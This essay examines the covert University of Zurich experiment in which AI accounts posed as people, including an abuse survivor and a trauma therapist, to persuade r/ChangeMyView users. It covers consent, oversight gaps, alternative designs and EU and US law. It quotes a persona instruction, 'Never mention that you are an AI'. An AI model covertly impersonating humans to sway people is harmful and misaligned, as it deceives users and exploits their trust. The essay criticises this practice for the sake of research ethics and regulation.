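Reading the released comment that defends the seasoning of Costco's chicken was surely no riskier than the rest of a day on Reddit. Hurst thinks the persona posing as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. On Reddit they sometimes do, so a defender could call such stories an ordinary risk of the forum. But a real survivor might reply to an invented one, describe what happened to her, and learn months later that she had confided in a program. That risk is well beyond an ordinary day's. Hurst admits that she might not have foreseen these personas if she had been on an ethics committee, but the researchers could see them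 because they read the comments.

**Rights and private information.** The researchers used software to infer people's ethnicity and politics from their old posts, and by using hidden AI personas they took away users' choice to debate only with humans. Both practices seem to have affected users' rights. It is less clear whether the condition on identifiable private information applies, because the posts were public and most users write under pseudonyms. If it does, the generic replies weaken the case for using profiles, since they earned nearly as many deltas without them, though testing whether profiling helps requires profiling someone.

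The American Psychological Association allows deception only if the study has significant prospective value and no effective alternative without deception is feasible, according to guidelines that Radford University reproduces. Researchers had plenty of other ways to test whether a model's arguments persuade people, but no other way to test whether they persuade people who don't know a study exists, because telling them would defeat the test. Any researcher can make deception necessary by narrowing the question in this way. A committee then has to decide whether answering the narrower question justifies the deception, and in this case it could reasonably have decided either way.

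The researchers disclosed the experiment voluntarily and set up an email address for people with concerns. But the moderators wrote the announcement that finally reached the forum, and they didn't mention any way for users to withdraw their data. Debriefing readers who never posted is a bigger problem. Alpert and Adams point out that nobody knows how many people the accounts interacted with. Someone who read the invented survivor's story in February and didn't return to the forum may still believe it.

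The researchers did not ask the moderators for permission. Hurst explains that the rule about community permission was originally meant for rural communities but also applies to schools, where researchers have to ask the administration before they turn up. She thinks the moderators deserved the same treatment because they had taken on the job of protecting a particular space.

Permission from a community also has limits. The moderators are unelected volunteers who can't consent on behalf of almost 4 million members. They could veto research that would embarrass them, and on a forum whose moderators were running fake accounts themselves, asking first would defeat the study. There is little reason to worry about that here. The moderators objected to this study's design, but one told Retraction Watch that the forum had taken part in a number of studies and was happy to help researchers, especially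 those who ask beforehand.

### Agreeing to be misled

The Common Rule has a separate provision for authorised deception, in which participants agree beforehand to be misled about part of a study. It covers "benign behavioural interventions", such as playing an online game or solving puzzles under different levels of noise (University of Arizona, 2022). A committee can exempt a study that meets these conditions from full review, though it may still require a debriefing, according to the University of Maine's *Deception & Incomplete Disclosure in Human Subjects Research Guidance*.

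The Reddit study falls far short of this rule because nobody agreed to take part. Accepting Reddit's terms of service is not a substitute for that agreement. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, write that using a platform does not amount to meaningful agreement to take part in research.

The University of Arizona adds that researchers shouldn't deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to participate. Applied strictly, this rule would forbid many experiments on hidden personas even with consent, since many people would rather not confide in a machine. Researchers can avoid this problem by telling participants in advance that their partner may not be human. Clarke, in *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research*, thinks deception and informed consent are incompatible. He proposes a weaker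 standard, indirect consent, that would still let some deceived participants choose whether to take part.

### What earlier experiments got away with

In a 1969 field experiment, the psychologist Stanley Milgram had people stand on a pavement and look up at a tall building, and passers-by looked up too. Nobody had asked them for consent, but it is hard to imagine anyone minding. Milgram's helpers, or confederates, took a few seconds of the passers-by's time and told them nothing false.

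Facebook's emotional contagion study caused far more trouble. For a week in 2012, the company changed what some users saw in their News Feeds to test whether more or less positive content would affect what they posted, and it found a slight effect. When the results appeared in 2014, people complained that Facebook hadn't asked for consent and that manipulating emotions could do harm.

The Facebook study was worse than the Zurich one in one respect, because Facebook's users hadn't invited anyone to influence them, whereas people on r/ChangeMyView had asked for counterarguments. But Facebook only changed which posts users saw, while the Zurich researchers invented people. Several scholars who spoke to The Atlantic considered the Zurich study worse, and Fiesler said it "felt a lot more personal". Being deceived by someone who seems to have read your post and shared your experience is more like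 a betrayal than seeing a gloomier selection of updates.

Krafft and colleagues wrote their guidelines for using bots as confederates with Facebook's troubles in mind. They wondered whether people would object less to an experiment run by fellow users than by a powerful company. The anger on Reddit suggests they would not, at least when the fellow users turn out to be fake.

Krafft and colleagues' guidelines ask researchers to use bots only on sites, or parts of sites, where bots are already present, and to have them behave as ordinary users do. Researchers should avoid explicit deception, which includes having a bot misrepresent facts or become unduly personal. They should follow a site's terms unless the research question absolutely can't be answered otherwise, and get their ethics committee's approval before breaking those terms. Krafft and colleagues offer as a model a Twitter experiment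 in which bots that didn't pretend to be human asked people, in randomly varied wording, to volunteer for activism.

The Zurich researchers followed some of this advice. Krafft and colleagues recommend human supervision in sensitive research, and the Zurich team reviewed the comments. But a bot that claims to have survived abuse is highly personal. The ethics committee had also advised that participants "should be informed as much as possible", according to The Atlantic, and that the platform's rules "should be fully complied with", according to Engadget.

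Krafft and colleagues suggest a stricter rule, allowing bots only where users know about them. This would answer the possible defence that r/ChangeMyView was probably full of undetected AI already, so a few more accounts exposed people to nothing new. Without the rule, every covert campaign on a forum would make the next covert experiment there more acceptable.

Economists generally forbid deception for a more practical reason. They worry that people who have been tricked will expect tricks in every later experiment and behave differently even in honest ones. Covert experiments on forums face the same problem, because they depend on unsuspecting users and each exposed experiment leaves fewer of them. Amy Bruckman, who has studied online communities for more than two decades, was among those who feared the uproar would damage research that uses more conventional methods.

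### Treating persuasion like an infection

Doctors have long run challenge trials, in which they deliberately infect healthy volunteers, for instance to test a vaccine. Sen and colleagues propose borrowing from the rules for these trials in what they call social challenge studies, meaning research that deliberately introduces a risk such as deception or loss of privacy. Their examples include the Reddit experiment and one in which University of Minnesota researchers sent flawed code to the volunteers who maintain the Linux operating system, without telling them, to see whether they would catch it.

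Doctors who run a challenge trial give the smallest dose that will work, exclude people at special risk, watch the volunteers closely and keep them from infecting others. In an online study, the dose is how often, how intensely and for how long people are exposed to the misleading content. Sen and colleagues consider a single mild falsehood a small matter, but repeated, emotionally charged lies unethical.

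Even slight exposure to an idea can affect what people believe. Clifford and Sullivan asked people 18 questions about conspiracy theories, of the sort researchers routinely use, and followed them for weeks. Answering the survey raised belief in the theories by 3%, so researchers had been spreading a little of what they were studying. The increase mostly disappeared when each question offered a choice between the conspiracy theory and another explanation.

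For studies that need complete deception, Sen and colleagues list further duties. Researchers should justify the deception to an oversight board, show that no less harmful method exists and limit the exposure. Where possible, they should debrief people and let them withdraw their data. If they can't ask individuals, they should get approval from the platform or the moderators. They should also be open about the study's methods and limits.

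By these standards, the Zurich researchers limited most people's exposure, since their personas rarely commented twice in a thread. But they couldn't screen out abuse survivors, they had no plan for people who became distressed, and anyone who opened a thread could read the comments.

A serious weakness of the medical comparison is that it supports studies with consent much better than covert ones. A malaria trial is acceptable because participants know they will be infected and agree to it, but a forum user who has never heard of a study hasn't agreed to take part. Sen and colleagues don't claim that medical standards transfer whole, and they say that consulting a community shouldn't replace individual consent. But their list still accepts a moderator's approval when asking individuals is impossible, while in medicine a community leader's approval would not allow a doctor to infect people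 who hadn't agreed.

### What the alternatives lose

The safest alternative is to use debates that are already over. OpenAI tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of r/ChangeMyView, which the subreddit's moderators cited as a more ethical design. Researchers can have a model answer an old post and ask consenting readers to compare its reply with the human ones. This shows which argument readers find more convincing, but not whether the model's reply would have changed the original poster's mind, because that person never sees it.

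Researchers can also ask people to consent to a possible attempt to persuade them. Velez and colleagues did this without revealing the topic or whether a participant's own chatbot would try to persuade them. They also built a system that immediately alerted them to sensitive or unsafe exchanges so they could respond. Ethics boards at Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt from full review.

The main drawback of recruiting people openly is that it limits who takes part. The researchers invited 4.97 million voters, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Participants knew they were in a study and, more importantly for research on hidden personas, that they were using a chatbot.

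Researchers can come closer to studying a hidden persona without lying by leaving participants unsure whether their partner is a person or a machine, as in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Surveys cited by Krafft and colleagues suggest that people find such omissions more acceptable than lies. But the setup still differs from a real hidden persona, whose targets may never wonder whether they are talking to a machine.

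Authorised deception can remove some of that doubt, because researchers may then say that the AI is a person, as Ballot and colleagues did in their COVID-19 experiment. Some of their participants still realised it was an AI. People who have agreed to be misled have a reason to look for the deception, so the method probably underestimates how well a persona would work on people who aren't looking.

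Debriefing matters more in these studies than in most because some participants come away with false beliefs. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent form warned that information in the study might not be accurate, and everyone whose chatbot had argued for a conspiracy theory went through a structured correction before leaving. Shen and colleagues also told participants afterwards about their assistants' hidden incentives. The Zurich researchers could not have debriefed people who read a comment and moved on.

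A simulated platform would allow experiments that private chats can't. Researchers could build a forum, invite people to join it for a study and fill some threads with personas that agree with one another. That would help show what a fake crowd adds to an argument. But the participants would have no reputation or friends on the forum and would lose nothing by leaving. Researchers can avoid involving people by having models play every user, but the results then show only how models respond to other models. Sen and colleagues recommend simulations mainly as a first step, to catch problems before real people are exposed to them.

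The most realistic alternative is to work with a forum's moderators. They could announce that for the next few months, members who sign up may receive replies from AI accounts posing as people. The moderators would hold the list of accounts and could stop the study at any time. At the end, the researchers would mark every AI comment, write to everyone who signed up and let them withdraw their data. Other users would still read the threads, so each thread would need a notice saying that it was part of a study, but not which comments were involved.

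People who signed up would probably be more curious about AI than the average user, and more suspicious of the replies. But with their consent, researchers could measure attitudes before and after each discussion and again months later, which would reveal far more than a delta does. They could also ask to keep data from deleted posts. Excluding such data seriously weakened the Zurich results.

Such a study would not have to be small, either. The released Zurich comments came from 1,515 threads, but the researchers analysed only 478 posts. If a third of the people who started those threads had signed up, the study would have had about 500 participants. With only a tenth, it would have had about 150, roughly the size of one of the three original groups, and the researchers would have needed to run it for longer or use more forums.

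The researchers would probably have needed a different forum in any case, since r/ChangeMyView's moderators reject undisclosed AI on principle. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article suggested that the researchers could have started their own forum, with rules that allowed the experiment. The reader conceded that it probably wouldn't have attracted enough people, but said this showed how much the experiment relied on a community that other people had built. If no established forum agrees, researchers can still test personas on people who know that a study is going on, though how people respond without warning would remain uncertain.

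## Who oversees this research, and what can they enforce?

An ethics committee at the University of Zurich saw problems with the Reddit experiment seven months before it began, but could only give advice. The university's management, a data protection commissioner and Reddit's lawyers became involved after the personas had stopped posting. The heaviest publicly known penalties were a formal warning and a ban on the accounts.

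### A committee that could only advise

The ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the experiment in April 2024. It was one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation, and the only one that used bots. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the committee called the experiment "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university said that such recommendations are not legally binding and that researchers are responsible for their own projects.

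The researchers described the review differently. According to Ho, they told forum users that the committee had reviewed and approved their approach. They also gave the moderators an approval number. Both accounts could be partly true, since a committee can let a study go ahead and still attach advice. The phrase "as much as possible" also let the researchers decide that telling people afterwards was all they could do.

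The committee's advice about platform rules was much clearer. r/ChangeMyView bans undisclosed AI, so if the committee could have enforced this advice, the researchers would have needed the moderators' permission or a different forum.

The committee may also have known too little about the plan. According to the CMV Mod Team, the researchers mentioned a provision that let them submit several studies together before settling the details of each. The moderators thought this invited abuse, and the researchers later switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee. Under the American Common Rule, researchers generally need approval before they change an approved study, and a review committee can suspend a study that doesn't follow its requirements.

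The moderator Logan MacGregor blames the system more than the researchers. In Community Signal's *University of Zurich Researchers Conducted an AI Persuasion Experiment*, he said that somebody should have been able to forbid the study. Even a committee with that power can't forbid what it doesn't foresee, such as a persona posing as an abuse survivor. But a firm requirement to ask the moderators would have stopped this experiment.

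### What happened to the researchers?

In reply to the moderators' complaint, the committee's chair wrote that a careful investigation had taken place, that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, and that the committee had no legal authority to stop publication. The university also considered the insights important and the risks minimal, so it saw no need to stop publication. The moderators had asked for a public apology from the university and a rule requiring moderators' permission for such research. They got a promise of stricter review, including coordination with online communities before future experiments.

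Public anger had more effect than the complaint. Within days of the moderators' announcement, the researchers decided not to publish. In the same period, the university told 404 Media that its authorities would now investigate "in detail" and review how it assessed such projects. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the researchers also offered a "full and deeply felt apology" and said they had permanently stopped using the data.

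The university then told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment started, and that none of its researchers or students were working on it while it ran (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). This makes the formal warning puzzling, since a university has little power over someone who no longer works there. It may have warned someone else, or the warning may have been mostly symbolic. Outsiders can't tell, because the university wouldn't name the researchers or their department.

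If the university's account is right, this kind of oversight also has a gap. A researcher can get a plan approved, leave the institution, and then carry out the plan under that approval number with no supervision from the institution that issued it.

It was also unclear which data protection authority was responsible. Dominika Blonski, the data protection commissioner for the canton of Zurich, supervises the canton's public bodies, including the university, while a federal commissioner supervises private individuals. Blonski was concerned by reports that the researchers had profiled Reddit users, but she told Swissinfo that she had not opened a formal investigation and first had to establish whether the university or private individuals had run the experiment. The chapter titles of her office's 2025 report, on datenschutz.ch, do not mention the experiment.

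Reddit made the strongest threat. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced "formal legal demands" against the university and the researchers, but did not specify them. Reddit could easily argue that the researchers had broken its user agreement, but it might have struggled to show a financial loss. The researchers soon promised not to publish or use the data, and that promise may have given Reddit much of what it could hope to win.

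By late 2026, no lawsuit, settlement or data protection ruling had become public, nor had any findings from the university's promised investigation. Some of these matters may have ended privately, but private outcomes do little to deter other researchers, who can't see what consequences the experimenters faced.

### Which experiments need approval?

Some Swiss ethics committees have binding power. Under the Human Research Act, in force since 2014, researchers need a cantonal ethics committee's approval before starting a project on human diseases or on the structure and function of the human body. Research on political opinions normally falls outside the act, even if it could distress people as much as a medical study, and universities decide how to review it.

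Dominique Sprumont, who heads the cantonal research ethics committee in Vaud, told Swissinfo that the Reddit researchers had wilfully broken the rules of a community built on trust. He also called the study's scientific quality "more than dubious". A cantonal committee can reject a medical study with such faults, but it normally has no authority over an experiment on political persuasion.

In the United States, oversight depends largely on who funds the research. Research that participating federal departments and agencies conduct or fund must follow the Common Rule. Many universities have policies that apply similar standards to their other research, but a company that funds its own experiment usually doesn't have to meet them. Maryland is an exception because state law extends the federal protections to all research on people there, whoever funds it.

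The table shows how these rules would treat the same covert experiment in different hands.

| Who runs the experiment | Must an ethics committee approve it first? |
|---|---|
| A Swiss team testing whether personas can relieve depression | Yes, under the Human Research Act |
| A Swiss university team testing whether personas change political opinions | Not under that act; the university's rules decide |
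| An American team with a federal grant | Yes, under the Common Rule, unless the study is exempt |
| An American university team without federal money | Usually, under the university's own policy |
| An American company using its own money | Generally not, outside Maryland |
| A private individual in the United States | Generally not, outside Maryland |

Work shared between a company and a university can also escape review. Facebook ran its emotional contagion experiment itself, and Cornell University's ethics board decided it did not need to review the study because the Cornell professor involved had seen only the results, not identifiable data about users.

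The Common Rule also defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, so a firm that tests personas only to improve its own campaigns may not be doing research under the rule. IntelEye, an Israeli firm, described its fake accounts as "defensive research and testing". If it had been an American company spending its own money, the rule would not have required anyone to review its plans.

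People who intend to share what they learn therefore face the most scrutiny. A propagandist could post the same comments without an ethics committee's approval. Other laws might still apply, including data protection law and the EU's AI Act, but they don't generally provide an independent committee to review an experiment before it begins.

### What journals, funders and platforms can do

Academics need to publish, so a journal that refuses unethical work may deter researchers whom an ethics committee can't stop. But journals and conferences often rely on local ethics review. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks authors whether they described the risks to participants and obtained approval from an ethics board or its equivalent. In its checklist, reproduced in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), NeurIPS acknowledges that requirements differ between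 countries and expects authors to follow its code of ethics and their own institution's guidelines.

The Zurich researchers could have told the conference that a committee had reviewed their study. The conference would have discovered the problem only by asking what the committee had advised and whether the researchers had followed that advice.

Journals can also act after publication. In 2014, *PNAS* added an expression of concern about consent to the Facebook study it had published, but left the article in place. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes another case, in which researchers retracted their own paper after complaints that it had distressed the community it concerned, although they had reported having ethical approval.

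Retraction Watch also cites a 2021 study of research using Reddit data, which found that only 13.9% of the papers mentioned an ethics board or something similar. This suggests that editors have not routinely asked authors to explain what ethics review, if any, their work received. The figure doesn't measure misconduct, because many Reddit studies only analyse existing posts, which may not require approval.

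Funders have more direct control. They can make a committee's approval a condition of a grant and stop paying if researchers ignore its terms, which would make the committee's advice contractually binding. MacGregor said he still had concerns about both the funders and the university. But an experiment like this one is cheap enough to run without a grant. If the software drafted 16 replies for each of the 1,783 comments, it produced about 28,500 short texts, which an individual could afford to generate.

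Reddit can ban accounts only once it has found them. A spokesperson told Research Live that it had identified most of the researchers' accounts before the disclosure and had since improved its detection tools. Alpert and Adams ask why it then waited for the moderators to complain before banning the accounts. It waited partly because it had already shadow-banned most of them and the moderators hadn't yet asked it to remove the rest. Reddit could also have recognised an account as fake without knowing that researchers ran it.

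The final ban had little effect on the researchers, since they had finished with the accounts. Reddit's checks also remain limited. According to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), the company asks for proof that a person runs an account only when it already suspects otherwise.

Reddit can also influence researchers by controlling access to its data. It has offered data to academics through a programme called Reddit for Researchers, and those whose work depends on such access would have a strong reason to follow its rules. Losing access would matter less to someone who can run an experiment by opening accounts and posting.

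Professional guidelines have even less force on their own. The Association of Internet Researchers publishes ethical guidelines that help researchers think through particular cases, but it can't stop a study or order a university to punish anyone. Its guidelines have force only when a committee, journal or funder requires researchers to follow them.

Experiments on unsuspecting Reddit users have continued, in at least one case with far less deception. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) describes that case. In April 2025, the month the Zurich experiment became public, the researchers began giving users $1 awards from two accounts, one that looked human and one that was openly labeled a bot. They chose recipients automatically from new posts and comments, so nobody could consent beforehand. They assigned the accompanying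 messages at random, so a user could be praised for "moral intuition and integrity" whether or not the post showed any.

The London School of Economics approved the design. Oda and colleagues excluded forums about politics, mental health and self-help, then used a word filter and GPT-4 to remove other sensitive posts. The final sample contained 2,442 posts and comments. Giving a random compliment is a much smaller deception than posing as a rape survivor. The study shows that researchers can limit the risks even when they don't ask for consent, but the recipients had no say in whether the researchers experimented on them or collected their posting histories.

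### Is it right to suppress the results?

The moderators argued that publishing the Zurich results would encourage other researchers to intrude on online communities, and that losing the publication was a reasonable consequence. MacGregor acknowledged that the findings were already easy to find online, but he worried that publication in a prominent journal would give them prestige and turn the forum into "just another sandbox for researchers".

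In its defence, the university weighed the value of the study against the risks to the people in it, but refusing publication couldn't undo risks those people had already faced. The moderators were concerned that publication would encourage more experiments. Nobody knows how many it would have encouraged, though academics have an obvious reason to copy methods that get papers into good journals.

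Withdrawal also keeps outsiders from checking the results against the full data, even though the claim that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people still circulates. Jaidka and Ahmed learned some things from the released comments, but those comments can't replace the original data.

One compromise would preserve the knowledge without rewarding the researchers. An independent statistician could follow the registered plan, correct the analysis where necessary, and publish the result with an account of the ethical failures, without crediting the original researchers as authors. Someone would first need to contact users and give them a chance to withdraw their data. After the researchers apologised, MacGregor was still asking whether anyone would notify the people who had interacted with the bots, and whether the researchers would delete the data.

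Deleting the data would protect users' privacy but make the results impossible to check. Refusing to publish a normal journal article seems right here, because the data were too weak to justify rewarding the way the researchers obtained them. That reasoning doesn't justify destroying the data before anyone independent has examined them. But if users also objected to an independent examination, their wishes should matter more than a better estimate of how many deltas the personas earned.

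### Making experiments public

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) calls the Reddit experiment unethical and asks ethics boards, journal editors and reviewers to be "extra vigilant" about research with generative AI. It offers them advice and lists guidance such as the researcher policy of another Reddit forum, r/AskHistorians.

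The Coalition also fears that companies will use the scandal against legitimate researchers. It says they did this after the Facebook study and again after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, was found to have exploited Facebook users' data. Companies cited unethical research and privacy as reasons to restrict outside researchers, it says, but kept experimenting on their own users. It thinks businesses are probably running many more unethical AI experiments, with less oversight than scientists have. It gives no evidence of how many, and the secrecy it complains about would make them hard to count.

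More vigilant ethics boards can't do much about experiments that nobody submits to them. The Coalition therefore also wants regulators and the technology industry to support transparency about experiments on the public, including those run by "some random person with a large language model". People would then learn how and when someone had systematically tried to influence them.

Its legal example is Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, which legislators passed in 2024 to take effect on 1 July 2025. The act requires social media platforms to publish descriptions of product experiments on 1,000 or more users, including the results. This would cover a platform that changed people's feeds to see how they reacted, as Facebook did. It would not have required the Zurich researchers to report anything, because they did not run the platform they used.

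Legislators could extend the disclosure duty to anyone who experiments on many people without their knowledge. Universities and established companies would have a reason to comply, since regulators can find and fine them. Disclosure would come too late for people who had already confided in a persona, but organisations that knew they would have to publish the details of an experiment might choose a less deceptive design.

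## Which laws and company rules apply to hidden personas, and can they be enforced?

The European Union has the broadest law on hidden personas. Its AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI and requires disclosure that many AI systems are AI. American laws mostly cover bots used to sell things or influence votes. AI companies and social media platforms forbid more than American law does, but they have to find the accounts before they can enforce their rules.

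### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The ban, in Article 5(1)(a) of the Act, has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, in *Prohibited practices*. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban split it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
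3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. People then take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. That decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A hidden persona easily meets the first two conditions, because running the accounts counts as use and the guidelines describe deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information to influence behaviour. The operator doesn't have to intend harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament added the other two kinds.

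The third condition is harder to meet. Regulators normally ask how the technique would affect an average member of the group it targets, though they can consider a particular person when the messages are closely tailored. They have to prove only that the technique was likely to change someone's behaviour, not that it did. Under the guidelines, the impairment can affect how people form opinions and beliefs, so the ban might seem to cover ordinary political persuasion.

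But changing a belief is almost certainly not enough, because the article requires a decision and the non-binding guidelines can't remove that requirement. Suppose a false teacher convinces a reader that physics teachers should earn more. She has a new opinion but hasn't made a decision. If she then signs a petition, she has made one, but it is hard to say whom it has significantly harmed. The guidelines mainly concern physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and treat wider harm to society as a possible addition to these. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that profiling people for political targeting could affect them significantly without causing significant harm.

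The ban is much more likely to cover a fake nurse who tells parents that the measles vaccine is dangerous. Some parents may trust her and refuse the vaccine, and their children may become seriously ill. "Karen", the invented mother who encourages parents to vaccinate, deceives them in the same way, but the decision she promotes protects children. Whether the ban applies therefore depends on the consequences of the deception, and most of the wrongs philosophers find in deception itself are left to other rules.

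The Act also doesn't cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. An army that used a language model to repeat the Pentagon's vaccine campaign in Europe could claim this exemption, even though the campaign could do the sort of harm the ban is meant to prevent.

Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The Commission gives the size of these fines as one reason to interpret the ban narrowly.

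### Elections have separate rules

A vote is a decision, but a voter who backs a different candidate hasn't obviously suffered any of the harms in the guidelines. The European Partnership for Democracy complains in *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices Under the AI Act* that the guidelines lack concrete examples about elections.

The Act deals with elections mainly by classifying AI systems intended to influence them as high-risk. Such systems are legal, but their makers must assess the risks before putting them on the market. According to European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines would include in this category a chatbot that political actors use to simulate political dialogue and win voters over to a candidate or policy. The chatbot would count as high-risk regardless of who ran it or whether it worked.

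The draft's high-risk category leaves out tools that voters don't deal with directly, including those that generate campaign material. A program that argues with voters would therefore be high-risk, while one that writes the same arguments for campaign staff to post might not be. An operator might then avoid the category by paying someone to post the program's output.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026).

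### The duty to disclose

The postponement didn't affect the substance of Article 50, which has required disclosure since 2 August 2026. Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explicitly include AI bots on social networks. A single reply counts as an interaction.

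The system must disclose that it is an AI by the first contact, and again whenever someone asks. A line in the terms and conditions, an invisible watermark or a vague word such as "assistant" isn't enough. The simulated nurse described earlier was instructed, "Never mention that you are an AI". A system that followed this instruction while talking to the European public would break the rule.

The guidelines say that an AI agent should also disclose the person on whose behalf it acts. A fully compliant persona would therefore reveal that it is an AI and whom it acts for, but Article 50 doesn't generally require it to reveal that it is trying to persuade. Revealing that aim is what weakened a chatbot's influence in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, though a plain AI label at least lets people decide not to reply.

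The duty falls on the system's provider, meaning whoever develops it and puts it into service under their own name. That includes an organisation that builds a bot for its own use, so an operator who connects a commercial model to a set of fake accounts may become the provider of a new system. A covert operator could argue that it isn't a provider because it never put its own name to the system, but a court would have good reason to reject that argument, since accepting it would reward concealment.

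Under the guidelines, an exchange is not a direct interaction with AI if a person properly reviews and sends every reply and is the main party to the conversation. It isn't enough that someone could step in. This exception would fit the Zurich experiment poorly, because a partly automated account posted the replies and the registered plan allowed researchers to review them shortly afterwards.

A second duty applies to published text. Organisations and professionals must label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, such as politics and public health, including text that expresses opinions. They can omit the label only if a person has reviewed the substance, including the facts, and someone holds editorial responsibility. The guidelines say that the responsible person or organisation should be publicly identifiable. A newspaper can meet these conditions, but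 an operator posing as an invented teacher would have to reveal its identity to do so.

The labelling duty has a significant gap because it exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activity. A hobbyist could therefore post AI-written political comments under a false name without a label. If the hobbyist builds a bot that replies automatically, the provider's duty may still apply.

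Police also have an exception. Under the guidelines, an "AI-undercover agent" need not say it is an AI if a law authorises its use against crime and protects other people's rights. Police using an invented neighbour to calm a mob might qualify, but a health agency using the Karen persona would not.

Breaking Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. National authorities do most of the enforcement. Providers must also put machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, including text. Those whose systems were already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. These marks could help platforms find hidden personas, but only if the marks survive copying and editing.

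### How far does the research exemption reach?

The Act excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, along with their outputs. Under the transparency guidelines, for example, researchers testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in a spoken conversation don't have to tell participants which one they are talking to. The guidelines on the ban also allow research into how people respond to deceptive AI.

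A covert experiment on a forum could therefore fall outside the Act altogether. This isn't certain, because neither example involves people who don't know they are in a study. The Zurich researchers also used commercial models, although they built the persona software for their experiment. A separate exclusion for testing AI systems before they reach the market doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. The guidelines don't explain how that limit would affect a purely scientific study on a public forum.

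If the broad reading of the AI Act's research exemption is right, the Act gives people less protection from deception by a scientist than by an advertiser in the same thread. Lawmakers left research ethics and data protection law, which still apply, to fill that gap. Ethics review did little to protect the Reddit users, but data protection law might do more for people whose politics and ethnicity a researcher has guessed from their old posts.

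The exemption ends when the purpose changes, so a laboratory that lent its personas to a political party after the study would have to comply like anyone else.

### American law follows the sale and the vote

California's bot disclosure law took effect in July 2019. It forbids using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity, but only when the operator also intends to deceive them about the content of the message in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law covers only sites with at least 10 million monthly visitors from the United States, and defines a bot as an account whose posts or actions are all or nearly all automated.

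If an AI persona poses as a teacher to argue about pay on r/ChangeMyView, the law doesn't apply because the persona isn't selling anything or asking for a vote. Even during an election, its operator could argue that the posts deceived nobody about their content because every claim about salaries was true.

| What the persona does | EU disclosure rules | California's bot law |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a diet pill with false claims | Apply | Applies |
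| Uses false claims to win votes for a candidate | Apply | Applies |
| Argues about immigration without mentioning an election | Apply | Probably doesn't apply |
| Makes the same argument, with a person reviewing and posting each reply | The text label may still be compulsory | Probably doesn't apply |

Newer state laws mostly protect customers and users of companion chatbots. Utah's 2024 law requires some businesses to tell customers who ask that they are dealing with AI. Maine's 2025 law prohibits chatbots that mislead consumers in trade and commerce. California and New York require companion chatbots to disclose that they aren't human, but none of these state laws was written to cover AI personas that argue about politics with strangers.

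The United States has no general federal law requiring bots to identify themselves, but federal rules cover particular uses. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices in robocalls need the same consent as other artificial voices, and the Federal Trade Commission banned fake reviews, including AI-written reviews attributed to customers who don't exist. No equivalent federal rule stops a campaigner from inventing a person to support a cause, such as a mother who opposes a vaccine.

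### The free-speech objection

American lawmakers have mostly limited their rules to commerce, partly because the First Amendment protects political speech most strongly. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court overturned a fine on a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it ruled for a man who had lied about winning the Medal of Honor, and rejected the idea that false statements are unprotected simply because they are false. An operator could cite *McIntyre* to defend an anonymous account and *Alvarez* to defend the teacher's invented career.

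People who use an AI program to write need free speech, even though the program itself doesn't. Someone who writes poorly in English may use a model to join a debate about her neighbourhood, and readers have an interest in hearing her argument. If platforms hid every post labelled as using AI, a disclosure rule would work much like a ban.

Enforcement can also threaten anonymity, a problem Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo discuss in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019). To prove that an account is a bot, the authorities may have to find out who runs it, and if they are wrong, they will have unmasked a real person. A government could also accuse an anonymous critic of being a bot as a pretext for identifying them.

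Supporters of disclosure can reply that a label doesn't ban any argument and need not reveal anyone's name. The interest in hearing an argument also doesn't obviously include an interest in being wrong about whether a person is making it. And the Supreme Court has accepted some compulsory disclosure in politics. *Citizens United* (2010) freed companies to spend on elections but upheld rules requiring disclosure of who paid for political advertisements.

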